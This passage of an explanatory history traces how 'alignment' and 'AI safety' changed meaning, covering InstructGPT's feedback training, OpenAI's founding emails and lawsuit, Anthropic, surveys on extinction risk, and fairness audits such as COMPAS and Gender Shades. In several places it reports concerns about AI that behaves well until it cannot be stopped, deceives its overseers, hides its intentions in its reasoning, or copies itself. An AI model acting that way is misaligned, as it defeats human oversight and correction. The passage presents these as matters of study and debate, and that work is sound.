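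Others in the same community thought Christiano's narrower definition left out urgent problems. A well-meaning AI might still corrupt people's values, for instance by giving them persuasive but wrong moral arguments, and his scheme counts this as a lack of competence. Motive and competence can also be hard to distinguish. If a machine watches the factory owner and infers an entirely wrong goal, it isn't clear whether it is trying to do what the owner wants and failing, or trying to do something else.

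The narrow definition is more useful for planning research because it picks out a property that an experiment might test. It misleads people only when they forget how much it leaves out. Christiano made that less likely by adopting a longer name, "intent alignment", which he used in an AXRP podcast interview (2021). *You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses the same definition and treats alignment as one part of AI safety.

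### Alignment as chatbot training

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. As Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a user got it to translate "apple" into French by typing a list of fruits with their translations and letting the model continue it. The model could translate, but it had no tendency to follow instructions. In Krueger's view, this turned alignment from a problem that most AI researchers dismissed into a practical one.

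OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced a remedy, a set of models called InstructGPT, and described it as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt. From these rankings a second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score so that

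probability that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred over the other, and a response that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. In the last step, further training adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring responses to new prompts.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85 percent of the time when comparing them with those of GPT-3, which was the same size. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3's. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25 percent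 fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but it did not significantly improve on two tests of bias.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI called a model aligned if it was helpful, truthful and harmless, and they counted bias and toxic language as harms. Concerns of fairness researchers thus became part of alignment, but the remedy changed. Fairness researchers had asked for audits and ways to contest decisions, while OpenAI's method relied on further training with ratings from people the company had hired.

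Bostrom had warned of a machine that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, and none of these tests would reveal one. A model can therefore be aligned in Ouyang and colleagues' sense without reducing the existential risk. OpenAI also warned that models that follow instructions may be easier to misuse, and that they would have to learn to refuse some requests. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) illustrates this with a helpful tutorial and a deceptive phishing email, either of which a model can learn to write by imitating examples. Somebody has to decide what the model should refuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own usage policies influenced the training.

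But the companies' use of the word also had roots in earlier research. Christiano, Amodei and others had developed learning from human feedback in 2017 as alignment research, using simulated robots and Atari games, and Christiano later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. He distinguishes between teaching a model to understand instructions, which makes it more capable, and teaching it to follow instructions it already understands, which he counts as alignment. InstructGPT mostly fits the second description. OpenAI reported that the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in the original training, and thought it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

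### Superalignment and the search for other words

Some LessWrong readers complained that OpenAI was calling ordinary product improvement "alignment". Christiano replied that the word had never meant only keeping AI from killing everyone, and the 2014 definitions support him. But Soares and Fallenstein had used "aligned" only for machines smarter than people, so the readers were right that applying it to a chatbot was new.

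In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on systems much smarter than humans. The new word was useful because "alignment" alone no longer implied superintelligence. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to that amount. According to one of them, the company never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, which could have meant 5 percent a year or almost nothing until the fourth year.

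In *Alignment and safety part one* (2026), Krueger describes how far the meanings of "alignment" and "safety" had shifted. He quotes a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he had called "alignment" the term more specific to existential risk. Christiano, like Krueger, accepts "AI existential safety" as a replacement, and has some sympathy for a joking alternative, "AI notkilleveryoneism".

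Krueger's main complaint is that every confusion about "alignment" makes the situation look better than it is. Developers who call a model aligned usually mean that it seems aligned to them. Checking whether it really is aligned is a separate problem, which he calls the assurance problem and thinks may be harder than alignment itself. Developers also talk as if a model either is or isn't aligned, although every existing model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much misbehavior would be tolerable in a system with great power.

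The loose meaning of "alignment" matters when researchers decide what to work on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, who had written about the threat of extinction in 2024, lowered his estimate of its probability from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Such confidence depends on the good behavior of today's models carrying over to more capable ones. Krueger doubts that it will, partly because companies plan to have AI systems design their successors, which may work quite differently.

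*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that researchers should qualify the word "alignment". It separates three aims: doing a task reliably, avoiding harmful social trends, and avoiding a takeover by AI. Progress on one may set back another. A model that makes up fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but if it had hostile goals, its better grasp of reality might help it deceive its overseers. A developer who penalizes a model for objectionable statements in its written reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions.

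Jha and colleagues also warn that because the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between these aims, an auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the real worry was that it might copy itself. They show that the aims can conflict but leave the question of how often to experiments. They concede that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data, serve more than one aim.

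Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, keeps the word "alignment" but ties it to a specific harm, the loss of control over superintelligent AI. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he defines a solution as avoiding that harm while still getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

### Aligned with whom

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) compares "alignment" to political slogans that, like Wang's boundary objects, unite people because nobody defines them exactly. People who talk about alignment leave unsaid whose values count. Quanta Magazine's 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* adds that people often act against their own values and change them over a lifetime.

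Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned InstructGPT with a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not with "human values" more broadly. More than 96 percent of the text in their dataset was in English. Even within this small, selected group, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. OpenAI conceded that the average rating could be the wrong target, since a minority's preferences should carry more weight when a text disproportionately affects that minority.

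Other critics think companies benefit from leaving the question vague. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that much of this work solves the old problem of building a product people will pay for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up Gebru and Torres's charge that describing AI as dangerous and in need of steering lets its developers evade accountability. The first criticism fits InstructGPT, which OpenAI's customers were already using. The second is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that regulators or courts would otherwise have held the companies to account.

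Russell denies that he wants to give machines one official set of values. He told the magazine Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set. In slides on value alignment, he lists differences between individuals and cultures as an obvious difficulty, but he is hopeful because machines can learn from a vast record of what people do and how others react. The factory's system might learn from such a record what the owner and the people downstream want, but it can't learn from it whose wishes should prevail.

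Christiano's definition doesn't specify who the operator should be. A defender can reasonably answer that a machine nobody can direct is dangerous under any government, so researchers should first learn to direct machines. Krueger replies that competition may then decide whom the machines serve, and that the machines could end up aligned with companies that care more about profit than people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises a related worry that individually safe AI systems may still undermine social institutions when enough people use them. In the river example, an AI better aligned with the owner would pollute more efficiently, and the people downstream would still need an environmental agency or a court to stop the pollution.

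## OpenAI's founding papers and the companies formed in the name of safety

In 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, feared that Google would build a superhuman machine and so decide, at least at first, whom it served. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. That December Musk and Altman announced OpenAI as a nonprofit rival. Musk left in 2018 and later sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, arguing that the organization had abandoned its founding mission. The trial, in April and May 2026, made many of the founders' emails public.

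Both sides chose which emails to publish. OpenAI (2024) had already released some to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The emails are still the best evidence of what the founders meant by "safe", which changed from one email to the next.

### Wide distribution and a veto on release

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the 50 or so best researchers, pay them as a startup would, and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman's only stated worry was who would get there first, and he didn't mention accidents or runaway machines. The Singularity Institute had also hoped that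 the right people would build a superintelligence before the wrong ones did, but it meant people who understood the design problem, while Altman was concerned with who owned the result.

A decade later, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that it began with a conversation around a kitchen table about developing the technology for humanity rather than for private profit. This account matches the emails but leaves out the rivalry with Google.

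On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The new lab would create the first general AI, a system that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. Such a system was later usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The lab would use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Safety here mainly meant giving many people the technology so that nobody could dominate the rest. Brockman explained this reasoning the following March, when he wrote to a Wired fact-checker that many agents with about the same capabilities can keep any one bad actor in check.

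Distributing AI widely addresses misuse and concentrated power if defending against an AI is about as easy as attacking with one. It doesn't address Bostrom's worry about a machine that resists its operators, since more copies of such a machine would make things worse. Altman's plan, to which Musk replied "Agree on all", was also less distributed than it sounds. When it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz.

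By October Altman had suggested a Safety Board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to an exhibit that Field summarizes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He and Musk would be its first two members, and up to three others might join within a year. On 20 November he proposed giving the veto to the ordinary board of directors instead. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. In his reply, Musk objected to paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it, but he did not address the rule.

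A board's power to veto a release protects the public from a product that the board recognizes as dangerous, but it doesn't prevent the harm that a machine of the kind Bostrom described could do inside the lab during training or testing.

In private, Musk called AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat". But the drafts he and Altman exchanged on 8 December for the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's announcement were about benefiting humanity and keeping the power of AI out of the hands of a few. Neither draft mentioned extinction or used the word "safe". Musk reminded Altman that the release was meant to attract talent.

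Distribution and the veto soon came into conflict. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, largely agreed. If progress came suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, openness would make it easier for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the short term. Later that year OpenAI told the American tax authority that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued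 company*.

### The quarrel over control

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers concluded that they needed far more computing power than donors were likely to pay for. Sutskever thought AGI might take less than $10 billion in hardware. He, Brockman, Altman and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company and then argued for weeks about who would run it. One proposal gave Musk 51.2 percent of the shares and the other three 11 percent each.

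On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", printed in full in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They wrote that the planned structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", while OpenAI existed to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might become such a dictator, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become one. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier.

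Musk replied the same day that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In another exhibit, Altman reported that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the OpenAI donor Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the move toward profit.

The danger discussed in this email comes from a person, and the remedy is a rule about votes and shares. Nobody in the exchange discusses how to make the machine do what people want. A few other people at OpenAI were working on that. In July 2017 Dario Amodei told an interviewer that the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Sutskever put OpenAI's whole staff at 55 that month.

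### The certificate, the charter and the verdict

Press reports on the trial quote OpenAI's founding promise as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and Field lists an exhibit with that purpose as the articles of incorporation filed on 8 December 2015. But the certificate that OpenAI filed in Delaware on that date states a different purpose, which is to fund AI research and the development and distribution of the technology. It adds that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The purpose clause doesn't contain the words "general intelligence", "humanity" or "safe". OpenAI sent a copy of the certificate, bearing the state's filing stamp, to California's registry of charities with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

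The famous clause must therefore come from a later version. The California form asked for the articles and all amendments, and OpenAI attached only the original articles, so the change probably came after August 2017. Delaware requires a restated certificate to give the date of the original filing, which may explain the confusion.

The change in wording matters for any claim that OpenAI betrayed its founding documents. Musk suspended his quarterly donations of $5 million in August 2017, so he presumably made them under the original version, which offered donors a hedged promise of openness and no promise about safety. The later version replaced "open source" with "distribute". The veto on dangerous releases is also hard to find. The bylaws OpenAI filed with the form have headings for committees, officers, conflicts of interest and grants, but none for dangerous technology or a safety board.

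| Document | Purpose | Mention of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original certificate, December 2015 | Fund AI research, development and distribution | None |
| California registration, August 2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | OpenAI wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" |
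| Amended certificate | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | OpenAI may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AGI |
| Tax forms for 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Part of the mission |
| Tax form for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |

The charter is the fullest of these documents. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wiener would have recognized that as a description of mass unemployment, but the charter uses it as a measure of success. The charter addresses other dangers. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarizes OpenAI's commitments as avoiding harm and the concentration of power, cooperating with other institutions, and publishing research within safety and security limits.

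Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, quotes an unusual promise in OpenAI's charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter leaves OpenAI to decide which rivals qualify and when they are close. But another clause supports competing as a way to make AI safe, on the grounds that advocacy alone would be insufficient and OpenAI must therefore be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

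In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that was controlled by the nonprofit and limited investors' returns. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warned one group of investors that the mission of safe AGI took precedence over profit and that the company might never make a profit.

OpenAI then dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax form for 2024, as The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) pointed out. Gioino (2026), in Fortune, connected the change with the company's restructuring and with concern that profit would come before safety. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, noted that OpenAI also removed the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return. The deletion is weaker evidence of a shift away from safety than it looks,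 because the new sentence had been in OpenAI's charter since 2018.

The terms of the restructuring are better evidence, though mixed. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) under which the nonprofit keeps control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. According to Not for Private Gain's *November Update*, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. That requirement binds the company more firmly than a word on a tax form does. It also makes what counts as "safety" legally important, since a dispute about jobs, for instance, would presumably fall outside it.

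In May 2026 the jury in Musk's case found unanimously that he had sued too late, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* reports. It therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, or how far a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal. The idea of wide distribution had by then returned to OpenAI's official language. Just before the trial, Altman published five principles, which The Independent's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* (2026) lists as democratization, empowerment, resilience, adaptability and universal prosperity.

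### Anthropic, and the statement against it

Amodei had worried since 2017 that companies would race one another and neglect safety. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes the following years as a struggle between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman usually won. Alexander is a blogger sympathetic to the safety movement, and Brockman might describe those years differently.

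In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They presented it as a safety company, and it also built some of the most capable models in the world. The justification was that if others, now including OpenAI, were going to build dangerous machines anyway, people who took the danger seriously should be at the front. Altman had made a similar argument about Google in 2015. Evidence at the trial confirmed that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed a merger in 2023, during the few days when OpenAI's board had removed Altman.

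On 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the complaint was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have all meant the same thing by "safe". The statement applies the word to a company's conduct, so a lab could be judged unsafe even if its models passed every test of their behavior.

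### Did the industry invent existential risk?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were gambling with people's lives. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in a post (reproduced in Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Others in the field supported him. Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

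The standfirst of science writer Philip Ball's Prospect article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI's threat to humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best, and rarely ask where their claims come from. Ball sees the dispute as one about framing and thinks that arguing over probabilities concedes too much.

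Other critics name specific motives, which Alexander sorts into three kinds. They accuse companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise the power of their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulations that only large firms can meet. The last is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules serve an industry instead of the public.

The charge is wrong about where the idea came from. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed the modern argument before any of these companies existed. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and says Coxon's claims were not new. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. The industry was also divided once it took an interest, and in 2016 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called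 Musk's fears "hysterical". Mostly, the idea helped bring about the companies, since fear of a superhuman machine in the wrong hands was among the reasons for founding OpenAI.

Alexander's other evidence is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander also names employees who gave up large sums by leaving, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

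The survey he cites matters more than a few prominent names, which can be found for almost any view. It covers 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, and he writes that most were academics without company ties. He reports that over half put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 percent or more, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey organizers' summary page, confirms the 2024 date and the number of respondents but gives no percentages.

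*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from the previous round, in 2023, and gives a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 researchers who received this version. If Alexander is right, the median at least doubled in a year. It may have, but AI Impacts asks about extinction in several slightly different ways, and one version already had a median of 10 percent in 2023. His figure could therefore reflect the choice of version as much as a change in researchers' views. "Over half" is less secure than the finding that the typical AI researcher gives extinction, or something like it, at least a 5 percent chance.

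Who answers such a survey also makes a difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to people attending a talk at Harvard, and their median answer before it began was between 40 and 60 percent. AI Impacts tried to avoid this kind of self-selection. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors, left risk out of the invitation and got answers from 15 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, reports three results that bear directly on the charge:

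- Researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5 percent.
- People who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave 5 percent.
- The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016, when OpenAI was only months old.

Company publicity cannot easily explain these answers. But they are weak evidence that the danger is real, because people who have barely considered a subject have little basis for any estimate. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that putting the question in these terms gives weight to the idea of an apocalypse. Grace replies that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over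 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development, a view that a company selling a frontier model would not want them to hold.

### Who benefits now

Alexander's reply deals mainly with motives, but people can benefit from an idea that they sincerely believe and that is older than their industry. OpenAI's founders did so from the beginning. In December 2015, when they expected DeepMind to make their recruits better offers, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The mission helped OpenAI hire people for less than its competitors paid, although OpenAI also raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch.

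The evidence for hype is weaker than the evidence for recruitment. The founders kept extinction out of the draft opening of their announcement, where it would have got the most attention. The later warnings haven't made the industry popular either. Axios wrote after the trial that public approval of AI was lower than approval of the war in Iran. Some investors, however, may well take a warning about superintelligence as a sign that a company is close to building it, though nobody has shown how much of any company's value depends on that.

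Critics writing in Scientific American complain that talk of extinction draws discussion and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. If it does, it harms those causes equally whether or not Amodei is sincere. Showing that he was worried in 2013 therefore doesn't answer the complaint. Testing it would require looking at budgets, laws and news coverage.

The emails contain only a hint that Altman sought an advantage through regulation. In May 2015 he promised that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then presenting it as the thoughts of someone who was now building AI. He was timing a public appeal to suit his own project. A critic alleging regulatory capture would need to identify a specific rule that a leading company backed and that burdened its rivals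 more than itself.

Ball's strongest point is about authority, and Alexander's survey doesn't refute it. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone good at estimating the probability of extinction, but it doesn't make LeCun's reassurance reliable either.

Altman in 2015 and Anthropic's founders in 2021 thought advanced AI could be dangerous and concluded that they should build it themselves. The companies benefit most from this conclusion, which many people who share their fears reject. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI see a similar danger, that superintelligence could kill everyone, but they argue against building it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The case for building it depends on two further claims, that nobody can stop the others and that this particular group is more careful than the others, and the group's members had a financial interest in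 both.

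## Fairness research and its dispute with AI safety

Many of the people who say that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination belong to the field of fairness research. The field grew alongside AI safety and took shape between 2014 and 2018, while researchers worried about superintelligence were settling on the word "alignment". Its founders studied programs that banks, employers and courts were already using, and they could often count the people those programs had misclassified.

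### From a workshop to a conference

On 12 December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal, at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a review of "big data" that President Obama had ordered that year. The review warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The organizers asked how a program could stay accurate without discriminating, and how to test whether a program already in use complied with a policy.

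The subject was new to most of the audience. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who spoke on a panel, recalled in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that she had left her job in 2011 to study these questions, when hardly anyone else seemed interested.

The conference now called FAccT first met in New York in February 2018. Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* describes it as the successor to several workshops, with a wider range than machine learning alone. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google had founded the AI Now Institute at New York University a few months earlier. They studied labor as well as bias from the start. Their 2017 report urged courts, schools and welfare agencies to stop using "black box" systems that outsiders couldn't examine.

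### ProPublica's test of a risk score

The field's best-known case came from journalists. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman in Florida. She and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when the child's mother ran after them. A program called COMPAS rated Borden a high risk for future crime. It gave a low rating to a white man who had served time for armed robbery and had now shoplifted $86 worth of tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and the man was in prison for another theft.

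Because one pair of cases proves little, ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

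| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk, and rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to get a lower-risk rating. Northpointe defended the program with figures like those in the last row, which meant that a judge could expect a higher-risk rating to mean about the same thing for either group. ProPublica answered that this was the customers' view of the test, and that the test looked very different to a defendant it wrongly marked as a future criminal.

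*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the data. The reporters had included some rearrested people who should have been left out because their two years weren't up. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It also lowers the percentages in the last row but hardly changes those in the first two. The extra people had all been rearrested, so they aren't counted in the first row, and in the second they add to both the numerator and the denominator. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

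### Why two reasonable definitions of fairness conflict

Suppose a test rates 100 people from a Green district and 100 from a Blue district as high or low risk. In both districts, 80 percent of the high-risk group and 20 percent of the low-risk group are later rearrested. A given rating therefore corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in either district, which is one reasonable definition of fairness.

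| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 people, 40 rearrested | 20 people, 16 rearrested |
| Rated low risk | 50 people, 10 rearrested | 80 people, 16 rearrested |
| Not rearrested, but rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Rearrested, but rated low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Under another reasonable definition, people who are not rearrested should be equally likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in either district. The test fails this definition, because it wrongly rates 20 percent of them high-risk in Green and 6 percent in Blue. The county could raise the Blue figure to about 20 percent by moving a dozen Blue people from low to high risk. But most of that dozen would never be rearrested, so a high-risk rating would then mean an under 60 percent chance of rearrest in Blue and still an 80 percent chance in Green. The two definitions conflict because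 half of the Green group is rearrested but only about a third of the Blue group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that no method can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in each group, that people who will reoffend get the same average score in each group, and that the same is true of people who won't. The proof applies to human judges as well as computers. Even meeting the conditions approximately is possible only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds.

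The proof shows why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about their figures. It doesn't settle which definition of fairness a court should adopt, because that depends on whose mistakes matter more. It also takes the difference between the groups as given. COMPAS predicts arrests, so if the police patrol Green streets more heavily, some of the gap between the districts reflects policing rather than crime.

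American federal prisons now have a different form of this problem. A 2018 law requires the Justice Department to check its risk tool for racial neutrality every year and publish the result. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people released in one year. Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners were less likely to reoffend than white prisoners with the same general score, so the tool fails the test that COMPAS's defenders said COMPAS passed. Eligible prisoners in the lower-risk groups can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programs, and the rest only 10, so an inflated score can reduce the credit someone earns. The prison service is trying to measure reconvictions instead of arrests, which might remove part of the bias.

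### Gender Shades and what came after it

At the 2018 conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) presented *Gender Shades*, a study of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In existing collections of test photographs, 80 to 86 percent of the people were light-skinned, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified the members' skin on a standard six-point scale.

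| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% wrong | 20.8% wrong | 0.0% wrong |
| Face++ | 10.0% wrong | 34.5% wrong | 0.8% wrong |
| IBM | 12.1% wrong | 34.7% wrong | 0.3% wrong |

A company that published only the first column could have called its product ready for the market. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the pictures were uniformly good, to check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

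The companies reacted to the publicity. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent and IBM's to 17 percent. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, had an error rate of 31 percent for the same group.

Gender Shades tested programs that guess a person's sex, not programs that recognize who someone is, though people often cite it as a study of face recognition. The American standards agency NIST tested recognition in 2019 and found that most programs' accuracy varied between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* separates two kinds of error. Programs tend to miss a true match when the photograph is poor, for instance when the lighting is too dim for dark skin, and better cameras would help with this. They tend to match two different people when the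 faces are similar, even in perfect pictures, and having too few faces from a group in the training data can make this worse.

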